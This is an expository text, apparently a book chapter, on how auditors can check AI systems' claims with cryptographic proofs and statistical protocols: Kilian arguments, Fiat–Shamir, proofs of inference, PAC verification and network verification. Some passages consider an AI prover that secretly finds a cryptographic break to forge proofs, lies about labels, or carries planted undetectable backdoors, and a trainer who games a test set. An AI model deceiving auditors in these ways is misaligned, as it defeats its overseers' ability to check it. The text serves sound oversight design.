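In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how a cryptographic fingerprint of only a few dozen bytes can commit a prover to a whole PCP. After sending the fingerprint, the prover can't alter a symbol that the verifier asks about unless it can break the cryptography. Relying on cryptography weakens the guarantee, because soundness now holds only against provers that can't carry out a certain computation. Cryptographers call such a proof system an argument.

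### Kilian's four messages

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, such as 32 bytes. Woodcock and colleagues call a hash function collision-resistant if it is hard to find two inputs with the same output. Such pairs always exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs. For a good function with 32-byte outputs, the best known way to find a pair is to hash random inputs until two outputs match, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 10²² years at a billion attempts a second.

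If the prover hashed the whole PCP at once, the verifier would need all of it to check a single symbol. A hash tree, which Ralph Merkle invented in the late 1970s, avoids this. For a proof with eight symbols, the prover hashes each symbol, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, the root. To open the third symbol, it sends that symbol and three hashes: the hash of the fourth symbol, the hash covering the first two, and the hash covering the last four. The verifier hashes the third symbol, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Doubling the length of the proof adds only one hash to each opening.

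Kilian's protocol has four messages:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family and sends its description.
2. The prover writes the PCP, builds the tree with this function and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses its coins, works out which positions of the PCP it wants to read, and sends them.
4. The prover opens those positions.

The verifier then recomputes the root from every opening, and if every result matches, it runs the ordinary PCP test on the symbols. The verifier picks the hash function itself because somebody may already know a collision for any particular function, and that collision would be of no use against a newly drawn one. Researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published a collision for the older function SHA-1 in 2017, so a language model could have seen it in training.

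For a PCP of 2⁴⁰ symbols, about a trillion, an opening needs 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. A hundred openings take about 128 KB, and twenty such runs, enough to bring the error below one in a million, take about 2.6 MB. The prover can save around a fifth of that by sending each hash only once when several openings share it. Building the tree takes about 2.2 trillion hashes, or less than 40 minutes at a billion a second. Most of the prover's work is usually writing the PCP.

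To see why cheating requires a collision, suppose that some prover often gets a false claim accepted. In principle, we could repeatedly reset this prover to the moment after it sent the root, ask about other positions, and record the answers. If the answers never contradicted each other, they would form one fixed string that passes the PCP test more often than any string can when the claim is false. So at some point the prover must open the same position in two different ways, say as 0 and as 1. The two openings start from different values and lead up the tree to the same root, so somewhere along the way two different inputs produced the same hash. Anyone with such a prover could therefore use it to find collisions.

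### One protocol for all computations

Silvio Micali built on Kilian's protocol in 1994 with computationally sound proofs, or CS proofs. He wanted short proofs for computations of any length, with an honest prover whose work depends on how long the computation actually takes. In 2002 Boaz Barak and Oded Goldreich defined universal arguments, which have the same aim but need only a weaker assumption about the hash function.

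A statement in a universal argument consists of a program M, an input x and a time limit t. The prover claims that there is some string w, called a witness, with which M accepts x within t steps. The witness might be a satisfying assignment, a formal proof or a file of loans. Computer scientists call such a computation nondeterministic because the definition leaves w open. Barak and Goldreich set four conditions:

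- The verifier's running time is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the statement.
- An honest prover that has a witness always convinces the verifier, in time polynomial in the number of steps that M takes with that witness.
- A prover with polynomially bounded computing power has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement.
- If such a prover convinces the verifier with more than negligible probability, an efficient procedure with access to the prover can recover the bits of a witness. This is the weak proof-of-knowledge property.

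The limit on the verifier's time matters because the statement contains t as a binary number. If t is 2⁶⁰ steps, about a billion billion, it takes up 61 bits, and doubling it adds one more. An auditor can therefore check a month of an AI system's work on the same laptop as a second of it. Unlike GKR, the protocol also works when each step depends on the one before, and when the computation needs as much memory as time.

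The limit on the honest prover's time matters because an AI system that searches for an answer doesn't know in advance when it will find one. It can state a limit of 2⁶⁰ steps, finish after 2³⁵, and do only the work needed to prove a computation of 2³⁵ steps. But a polynomial limit on the prover's time still allows impractical amounts of work. A prover that needed the cube of the running time would take 2¹⁰⁵ steps and never finish, so the systems in use keep the prover's work close to proportional to the running time.

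Since one protocol covers every program, an auditor can have a single verifier program carefully examined and then use it for any computation an AI system presents, including kinds nobody anticipated when the auditor installed it. A separate checker for each kind of claim would mean more code to trust. The auditor still has to know that M is the right program.

Without the proof-of-knowledge condition, some useful statements would be empty. Suppose the regulator keeps a 32-byte hash of the approved model's weights, and the bank claims that some set of weights has this hash and gives the applicant her score. The auditor no longer needs to read the weights, which was a difficulty with GKR. But this claim is almost certainly true for any score, since countless other files have the same hash and some of them presumably produce that score. Soundness doesn't help here, because it only rules out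 proofs of false claims. Proof of knowledge does, because a prover that convinces the auditor must hold a file with the right hash, in a form from which the procedure could read it. If this isn't the approved file, the prover has found a collision.

Barak and Goldreich call the property weak for two reasons. The procedure may succeed much less often than the prover does, and it delivers the witness one bit at a time, because a witness for a very long computation may be too long for the procedure to write out. Micali had to assume that the hash function resists attackers with superpolynomial time, because the thought experiment above involves reading out the whole PCP, which can be that long. Barak and Goldreich weakened this assumption to ordinary collision resistance by using PCPs with extra properties that let the collision-finder work with a few positions.

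### Removing the conversation

Kilian's verifier sends only random choices. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that a prover could generate such choices itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. In Kilian's protocol, the prover would hash the claim and the root, and the result would determine which positions it must open. It can't know the positions before it has fixed the root, and anyone can repeat the calculation later. Micali used this method to turn the exchange into a single message. The bank could publish such a proof once, for every applicant and auditor to check. Cryptographers call these proofs SNARGs, for succinct non-interactive arguments.

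Micali's analysis treats the hash function as a random oracle, which returns a fresh random value for each new input and the same value whenever that input is repeated. A real hash function is a short public program, so this can only be an approximation.

The Fiat–Shamir method also lets the prover retry in private. Suppose the auditor uses 20 runs, so a false claim has about a one in a million chance of surviving. In a live conversation, the prover gets one attempt, and the auditor sees it fail. With Fiat–Shamir, the prover can change one symbol of its PCP, update the 40 or so hashes above it, and look at the new questions. A million attempts take roughly 40 million hashes, which is well under a second at a billion hashes a second. To raise the expected number of attempts to about 2¹²⁸, the proof needs 128 runs with 12,800 openings, or about 16 MB. Practical systems use more efficient tests,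 but they also have to allow for private attempts, and a more capable prover can make more of them.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a standard use of the Fiat–Shamir method can let a prover produce an accepted proof of a false claim. An auditor who can talk to the prover directly avoids this risk by choosing the questions.

### Three kinds of assumption

With an argument, unlike a statistically sound protocol, the auditor has to estimate how capable the AI system is. More computing power is the lesser worry, since 2¹²⁸ attempts are so far beyond any machine that a prover a million times faster still couldn't make them. A new mathematical idea could reduce the number of attempts needed, because 2¹²⁸ is based on the best attack that people know. Nobody has proved that collisions are hard to find, and a proof would also settle P versus NP.

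Proof systems rest on different assumptions, so an attack on one may not affect another. Many of the shortest proofs rely on elliptic curves, whose points can be added together. Given a point G, computing kG, the sum of k copies of G, is easy. Finding k from G and kG is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the best general methods need about 2¹²⁸ operations for the widely used 256-bit curves. In 2016, Jens Groth used elliptic curves to build proofs of under 200 bytes, regardless of the computation's length.

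A prover that can compute discrete logarithms can cheat in Torben Pedersen's commitment scheme. The prover commits to a number m by sending the point mG + rH, where G and H are fixed points and r is random. Suppose it finds that H = 7G. It commits to 3 with r = 5, which gives the point 38G. Later it can claim that it committed to 10 with r = 4, because 10G + 28G is also 38G. It can therefore change its text after seeing the questions, just as it could with a hash collision.

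A lattice is a regular grid of points in many-dimensional space, and lattice cryptography relies on problems that are hard to solve, such as finding the shortest distance between grid points. Cryptographers turned to lattices because a large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms quickly. The US standards body NIST chose lattices with extra algebraic structure for ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Some newer proof systems also use lattices for commitments.

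Kilian's protocol needs only a collision-resistant hash function. An algorithm for discrete logarithms or lattice problems doesn't find collisions in a function such as SHA-256. Hash functions have failed, as SHA-1 did, but they have much less algebraic structure to exploit. The verifier can also replace one without changing the rest of the protocol, though switching to 64-byte hashes would double each opening to 2,560 bytes.

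### The dispute of late 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. Ethereum researcher Justin Drake then warned that advances in ordinary mathematics could break elliptic-curve signatures, in the worst case within months. Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, replied that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of any weakening, as The Block reported.

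At the end of the month, Akshima, Eike Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum released a preprint on this problem. According to the Czech technology site Root.cz, their algorithm's expected running time on curves over b-bit prime fields is 2 to the power O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), while earlier general methods needed about 2 to the power b/2. The new running time is subexponential, meaning that its exponent grows more slowly than b. The algorithm runs on ordinary computers, but it depends on work in which OpenAI and Anthropic each claim to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long satisfiability problems must take. Other researchers are still checking that work.

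The formula doesn't threaten the curves in use. The O hides a constant that matters at this size. If we set it to 1 for illustration and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent for b = 256 is about 152, which is worse than the old method's 128. With the same constant, the new method would be faster than the old one only for fields of more than 65,000 bits. The preprint gives no concrete cost for P-256, the standard 256-bit curve, and nobody has publicly recovered a key with the new method.

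On 24 November three researchers at Zhejiang University posted a version that needs no randomness. Satoru Kanno, chief technology officer of the Japanese company GMO Connect, worked through its steps for P-256 in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"). He found that one stage of exhaustive search would by itself take far more computation than the usual attack. He saw no reason to change the 128-bit estimate, though he could not rule out faster variants.

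Six days later Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on results from unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that is faster than earlier ones on very large versions of some problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A review group of 21 cryptographers found that the number of quantum operations needed to attack real keys has at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Anthropic became less confident in structured lattices over the long term and more confident in unstructured ones, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The result does not affect hash-based signatures, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*.

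On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It referred to recent discoveries by AI companies but did not describe them. In a joint statement with two other US bodies, it said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The Block's *Elon Musk says Bitcoin is safe 'for now' as cryptography concerns spread* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal."

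Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who used to run security for the programming language Go, noticed that the NSA's list of algorithms to phase out included 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, an older system based on large numbers that are hard to factor. He concluded that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* reports his conclusion along with an objection from Ryan Hurst, who pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 in 2015 without anyone confirming an attack. Hurst's objection doesn't explain why the new list also names EdDSA, a signature scheme that uses another 256-bit curve.

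Because of the warning, Mozilla's Firefox browser will prefer the larger curve P-384 where post-quantum encryption isn't available. Mozilla had not learned the details, but it understood that there had been a substantial advance against at least one widely used system, and its engineers assume that well-funded states may now be able to break that system.

Adam Back, who runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream, replied that the advice did not show that anyone had broken 256-bit curves. The applied cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi agreed that it justified a faster transition but not panic. Knodel (2026) argues more generally, in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, that a weaker hardness assumption is not the same as a broken scheme.

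By 5 December there was a rumour that a new algorithm reduces the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, calculates that a 256-bit curve would then have about 85 bits of security instead of 128, so an attack would take around seven trillion times less work. He estimates that the energy for one attack would cost perhaps $100 million, with estimates ranging from $10 million to $1 billion. A 384-bit curve would still have 128 bits of security. Nobody has confirmed the rumour. If it is accurate, it probably describes a different algorithm from the Bochum one, because 2 to the power N/3 is still exponential.

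The sceptics are right that no practical attack has been published. But several of the most worried people have seen unpublished results, so the public record isn't enough to settle the matter. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA has known of a weakness for a decade. His evidence is circumstantial, but such a secret would be hard to detect from outside.

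This uncertainty is worse for a verifier than for most users of encryption. A shopper's bank details are fairly safe if an attack costs $100 million, but an auditor has to consider whether one particular prover can break the scheme. That prover may be the same kind of system that is finding the attacks. It could keep any attack it found secret, and a forged proof looks just like a genuine one. Guan and colleagues cite the October claims when they question whether it is prudent to base AI oversight on such assumptions.

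Kilian's protocol is safer than most against a highly capable prover because it relies on hash functions and gives the prover little time to attack them. A collision is useful only if the prover finds it between receiving the hash function and answering the questions, and an auditor could set a deadline of a few hours. Groth's proofs, by contrast, depend on public parameters that stay in use for years, and a prover that computed one discrete logarithm from them could forge proofs from then on. If either scheme fails in 2030, a check completed in 2026 still stands. Encrypted messages are more exposed to later failures, because an eavesdropper can store them and read them once the encryption is broken.

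The satisfiability results could also matter for hash functions, since an attacker can write the search for a collision as a formula. For SHA-256, a direct translation has more than 100,000 variables, and the attacker would have to reduce the exponent from that number to below 128 to beat random guessing. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that the reported algorithms don't reduce the exponent by even a fixed power, such as from L to L^0.9. So they are very unlikely to help against a hash function of this size.

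A prover that can break a weak elliptic curve could still deceive an auditor who uses a proof system based only on hashes. The auditor usually relies on a digital signature to confirm that the hash of the approved model came from the regulator. A prover that could forge that signature could substitute another model's hash and then give a valid proof about the wrong model. In a test of 40 well-known websites that Xataka describes, none used post-quantum signatures and 16 signed with the P-256 curve.

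### The cost of avoiding cryptography

An auditor can avoid these assumptions, but only for some computations or under some conditions. Cormode and colleagues show that a verifier that reads its input once, as a stream, can check every problem in NP if it relies on cryptography. Their general result with statistical soundness covers only NC, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and very small depth can solve. GKR needs no cryptography either, but it doesn't help with long sequential computations.

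For those, the verifier needs a way to keep a long text from changing. The options below are for a PCP of 2⁴⁰ one-byte symbols, except for the last row, Groth's system, which uses a different kind of encoding.

| How the verifier fixes the text | What the prover must be unable to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the whole PCP | Nothing | Receiving and storing 1.1 TB |
| Questions two provers separately | Communicate with the other prover | A second prover, and reliable isolation |
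| Resets one prover before each question | Keep notes that survive the reset | Control of the prover's machine |
| Receives the root of a hash tree | Find a collision | 128 KB per 100 openings, and 2.2 trillion hashes for the prover |
| Uses elliptic-curve commitments | Compute discrete logarithms | Slow curve arithmetic for the prover, and a trusted set-up; proofs under 200 bytes |

Statistical soundness doesn't always require more computation. Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptographic commitments in Flock, a recent SNARG, with resets. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster because it no longer had to compute the commitments.

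The bank's auditor can't use that method if the AI system runs on the bank's own machines, because the bank could record the earlier questions. The auditor also can't be sure that two copies of the system running there are isolated from each other. If the computation is too sequential for GKR, the auditor must either receive a terabyte of proof for each claim or rely on the prover being unable to break a cryptographic assumption.

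## Which claims about a trained model can be proved today?

All of these proof systems need an exact statement about a computation. A single run of a model qualifies, and engineers can now prove a run of a model with 400 billion parameters. An error rate is harder to prove because it refers to future cases, which the verifier can only sample. A claim about every possible input may cover more cases than any prover can run, and the methods for proving such claims work on much smaller models.

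### Proving that a model produced an output

In a language model, text passes through dozens of layers as lists of numbers. Sum-check can handle the matrix multiplications in each layer directly, but other steps, such as exponentials, square roots and rounding, don't fit low-degree polynomials. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to convert every number to an integer at a fixed scale, write the matrix products as polynomial constraints, and replace the other steps with look-ups in public tables.

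Suppose a step divides 1,000 by 256 and rounds to the nearest integer. The prover supplies the answer, 4, and a remainder, 104. The verifier checks that 1,000 + 128 = 4 × 256 + 104 and that the remainder is in a table of the integers from 0 to 255. Without the table, the prover could claim that the answer is 3 and the remainder 360, and the equation would still hold.

A proof can need hundreds of billions of look-ups, too many for the verifier to check one at a time. A method called LogUp combines them into a single equation between sums of fractions. If the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover looks up 1, 1 and 3, the equation is

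1/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 3) = 2/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 3)

The left side has one fraction for each look-up, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the prover used that entry. The verifier tests the equation at a random X. If the prover had looked up 5, the left side would contain 1/(X − 5), and no term on the right could match it.

A prover could look up the false value 5 exactly p times without the verifier noticing, because the arithmetic is modulo a prime p. The false look-ups add p/(X − 5) to the left side, which is 0 modulo p. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, prevents this by splitting the look-ups into batches smaller than p. Its prime is about 2.1 billion, and a proof for one long text needs about 700 billion look-ups. A small prime makes the prover fast, but numbers wrap around more easily. Modulo 101, for example,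 120 and 19 are the same number, so a prover could replace one with the other. Solberg therefore proves that both sides of every equation in Sable stay below p.

Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, where the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. That order can vary with the software and the number of requests the server handles at once. A tiny difference in the result can change one token (a word or part of a word), which may change every later token. Most provers avoid this by using an integer version of the model, so the proof covers only that version.

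Solberg measured how much this reduces accuracy. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, picks the same next token as the original at 86% of positions in a standard text collection. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scores 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. The bank would have to make its real decisions with the integer version, because otherwise the proof would be about a model it doesn't use. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) is part of early theoretical work on interactive proofs that allow approximate arithmetic. Such proofs could eventually remove this restriction.

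### What a proof of inference costs

*ZKTorch* (2025) reported a proving time of 599 seconds for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype its researchers built with partners at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. On one H100 graphics processor it proves about 110 tokens a second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to an Anthropic figure cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

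The table compares FlashProve and Sable with zkLLM, a 2024 system. The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
| Time to prove | 388 s for one inference | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
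| Size of proof | 183 KB | 18.8 MB per request | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 s | 17 s on 24 threads | 19 s on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commitments use | Elliptic curves | Hash trees | Hash trees |

zkLLM's proofs are small because they use elliptic curves, so they depend on the assumption that cryptographers began to doubt in late 2026. FlashProve and Sable need much larger proofs but avoid that risk.

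Generating a proof takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve takes about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load that Anthropic tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model. That comes to 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, at the public rental price that Solberg uses. A lender could afford this for a loan decision, but a chatbot company would struggle to pay it on every message.

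Both systems have gaps. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context. Solberg notes that each of its proofs checks a single token by default, and that a looser optional setting checks every token of a reply. FlashProve also doesn't cover random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. But its proofs reveal a little about the weights, and someone who collected about 20,000 proofs could work out a secret model.

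Software errors are another risk. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol sound in Lean and also wrote a verifier in Lean. The everyday verifier is a faster C++ program that has given the same result as the Lean one on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and someone still has to compare them by hand.

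Spot checks take much less computation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a few of them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tests randomly chosen blocks of the real floating-point computation and allows for rounding in each block. This avoids the need for an integer version of the model but weakens the guarantee. With the default settings, the verifier checks 315 samples and may accept a reply even if almost half of the computation or the tokens are wrong. Lowering that limit from half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving.

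This is enough to catch a company that quietly switches customers to a cheaper model, because nearly every block then changes. But a prover may need to change only a word or two to reverse one decision, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

### Proofs of training

To prove that a training run followed its stated recipe, the prover commits to the data, the starting weights and the random choices, and then proves every step. In each step, the training program runs the model on some examples, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affected the error, and adjusts the weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this as substantially harder than proving inference because a training run is long, often random and far larger.

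According to Liang and colleagues, Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, a small image classifier. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights, so nobody can prove their training this way today. Simpler models are more promising. *ZKBoost* (2026) is about proving the training of XGBoost, a decision-tree method that many lenders use for credit scoring.

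A proof of training would also help with later audits. In the ZkAudit scheme, the provider commits to the training data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask for the value of any function of the data and weights, such as the share of training records from one region. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) points out that private audits of this kind work when the auditor can specify the check as an ordinary computation.

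Liang and colleagues' protocol lets a trainer prove a model's score on test texts without involving the training run. The auditor first chooses a measure of performance, and the trainer commits to the finished weights. The auditor chooses the texts only after that, because a trainer who knew them earlier could train the model on them and get a misleadingly good score. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion.

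The paper's title calls this a proof of training, but the proof establishes only how well the finished model performs on those texts. A model trained on stolen data would pass if its score were good enough.

### Models that prove their answers

None of these proofs is evidence that the output is right. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which prove that each answer is correct without showing how they found it. Their scheme starts with a task that already has a sound verifier, meaning one that is unlikely to accept a wrong answer for every possible input. The trainer then teaches a model to give correct answers and prove them to the verifier on most inputs from some distribution. The model may fail to prove some correct answers, but this can't cause the verifier to accept a wrong one.

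"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" reports experiments in which a model proves its answers about greatest common divisors to a verifier. Suppose the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53 and sends the coefficients 1 and −1 as proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

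A transformer with 6.3 million parameters learned to answer almost every such question correctly. After training on examples of successful proofs, it could also prove its answer about 60% of the time. Further training, with the verifier's decisions as the reward, raised this to 78%. The success rate was 96% with training on proofs that also showed the steps of Euclid's algorithm, a standard way to find the greatest common divisor.

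For most questions that a bank or a doctor asks, such as whether an applicant would have repaid a loan, nobody can write a short program that checks the answer. In those cases, the best available claim is usually statistical.

### Claims about an error rate

A claim about next month's applicants concerns a distribution D that the auditor knows only through samples. The claim is that L(h) < 0.02, where L(h) is the probability that model h gives the wrong answer on a random case from D.

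Suppose the auditor works alone, drawing random cases and finding the right answer, or label, for each. If the model gets 149 cases in a row right, the auditor can accept the claim, because a model with a true error rate of 2% or more would do this with probability below 5%. But a model with a true error rate of 1% would fail this test more than three times in four. To tell 1% from 2%, with a 5% chance of a wrong verdict either way, the auditor needs about 1,550 labels. Telling 1.9% from 2% takes about 207,000, because the number grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference.

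Labels can be expensive or slow to get. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) mentions models that predict how proteins interact, where a laboratory may have to make, purify and image the proteins to get a single label. For a loan, the auditor may have to wait years to see whether the borrower repays.

A prover that knows the labels can supply most of them, even if the auditor doesn't trust it. The auditor asks it to label 207,000 cases, mixed with 3,000 more whose labels the auditor already has. To shift the measured error rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the prover has to lie about at least one case in a thousand. It can't tell which cases the auditor can check, so it has about a 5% chance of lying that often without being caught. Smaller shifts are harder to catch but gain the prover less.

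Canetti and colleagues credit this technique to Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff, who introduced PAC verification in 2021. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Their framework covers a stronger claim, that h is nearly the best model in some class H. The verifier either outputs a model or rejects, and the protocol must meet two conditions for chosen values of ε and δ:

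- Completeness: with an honest prover, the verifier outputs a model whose error rate is within ε of the best in H, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs a worse model with probability at most δ.

The prover can send h, but it has no single piece of evidence to show that nothing in H is much better than h. Proving this is difficult in a similar way to proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

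How much a prover helps depends on the class of rules. For one class of simple threshold rules, the verifier needs only about the square root of the number of samples a learner needs, but for another class it needs almost as many as the learner. Saachi Mutreja and Jonathan Shafer later showed that the number of samples the verifier needs must grow at least as fast as √d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class can fit. If d is a billion, √d is about 32,000.

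Other claims concern the population itself, such as how varied next year's applicants will be. In 2024, Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum built an argument system for any property that a computer could check in polynomial time given a full description of the distribution. It takes four messages and needs only collision-resistant hash functions. For a distribution over N possible cases, the verifier draws roughly √N samples, while an auditor working alone needs nearly N for some properties. For an application form with 40 yes-or-no entries, √N is about a million. With 300 entries, √N is far too many samples to draw.

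### Two competing provers, or none online

If one of two provers is honest, the auditor may need to find only one label. Both provers label all the cases. If their lists agree, the labels are right. If the lists differ, the auditor finds the label for one case where they differ and uses the list from the prover that got it right.

Canetti and colleagues also use two provers to choose between two models that are almost equally good. If one has an error rate of 0.010% and the other 0.011%, an auditor working alone would need over 11 million random labels to tell them apart. But wherever the models agree, they make the same mistakes, so the auditor needs labels only for a small random sample of the cases where they disagree.

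Cases where the two models disagree may be too rare to find by chance, so the provers have to supply them without choosing which ones. The auditor can number all the disagreements in order, draw a random number, and ask for the case with that number. If the provers give different counts of the disagreements, the auditor asks for the count in each half of the input space, then repeats the question on a half where their counts differ. For a form with 40 entries, 40 such steps lead to a single application, and the auditor can run both models on it to see which prover lied.

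The auditor has little work to do, but the honest prover may have to run both models on every possible input. Canetti and colleagues prove that every general protocol for this task has this drawback, even if the provers can read the weights, unless problems such as satisfiability have fast algorithms.

Protocols like these also require the prover to be available for every check. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes how a company can publish a model once, with a certificate that anyone can test later on data from their own population. Many training algorithms can be described as a series of questions about the data, such as which way a weight should move to reduce the error, with each question depending on earlier answers. If the learner reuses the same samples throughout, it can fit chance patterns in them. The best methods for answering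 k such questions to within an error of τ need roughly √k/τ² samples.

The certificate is the list of answers. A user can work out all k questions from it before looking at any of their own data, so the questions can't depend on chance patterns in that data. About (log k)/τ² samples are enough to check every answer. If the answers all pass, the result is valid for the user's population, even if the company trained the model on a different one.

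For a million questions, √k is 1,000 and log k is about 14. A network with a billion weights trained for 100,000 steps would need 10¹⁴ questions, one for each weight at each step. The user would still need few samples, but at an accuracy of 1% the list of answers would fill almost 90 terabytes. The user also has to repeat roughly as much computation as the original algorithm did, so the certificate reduces the number of samples needed but saves little computing time.

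All these methods assume that the samples come from the population the claim describes. If the economy changes next year, a proof based on this year's applicants may no longer apply.

### Claims about every input in a set

A customer might want proof that no change of up to 1% in her stated income would reverse the bank's decision. Testing random inputs can't prove such a claim, because it covers every input in a set.

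Most work on such claims concerns networks made of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether such a network has a counterexample in a given set is NP-complete. As with unsatisfiable formulas, nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every network that has no counterexample.

Suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1.5. A fast method bounds each unit separately. Each ReLU outputs at most 1, so the total is at most 2, which doesn't prove the claim. This method ignores that the two units can't both be positive. A verification tool can then split the problem by the sign of x. The output is x when x ≥ 0 and −x when x < 0. It is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim.

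Once a tool has fixed which ReLUs are on, the network is linear and its maximum is easy to find. If n ReLUs could be on or off, there may be 2ⁿ cases to check. Good tools split a ReLU into its on and off cases only where their bounds are too loose, and for small input sets most ReLUs never change state.

Katz and colleagues tested networks of 300 ReLUs that help aircraft avoid collisions. Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems in 2025. The largest network in the competition so far, an image classifier called VGG-16, has about 138 million parameters. Llama 4 Maverick has almost 3,000 times as many. Each VGG-16 problem covers small changes to the pixels of one picture. A claim about every possible applicant would leave far more ReLUs undecided than a claim about small changes to one application.

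A verification tool may have bugs, so some tools write out a proof that a simpler program can check. The proof can be very large if the tool had to split the problem many times, but an argument system could compress it for the auditor. *Certified but Private* (2026) concerns proving such guarantees about a network while keeping the network secret.

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can give some kinds of model a secret trigger for hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection will find.

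### Bounds from understanding the weights

If the auditor has an exact description of the input distribution, a prover could in principle calculate the model's average performance from its weights without sampling. The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues looked for shorter proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm it has learned.

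"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. With four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The transformer learned to attend mainly to the largest number and copy it to the output. If a proof can establish from the weights that both steps usually work, it doesn't need to check every input.

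Their proofs combine a program that reads the weights and returns a number with a theorem that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is essentially the number of operations the program performs. One of their programs sorts the inputs into groups and assumes the worst within each group, which takes on the order of 64³, or about 262,000, cases instead of 16.8 million. But this assumption lowers the number the program returns, because the program has to count a whole group as wrong if it can't rule out a mistake there, even when the model is right on every input in the group.

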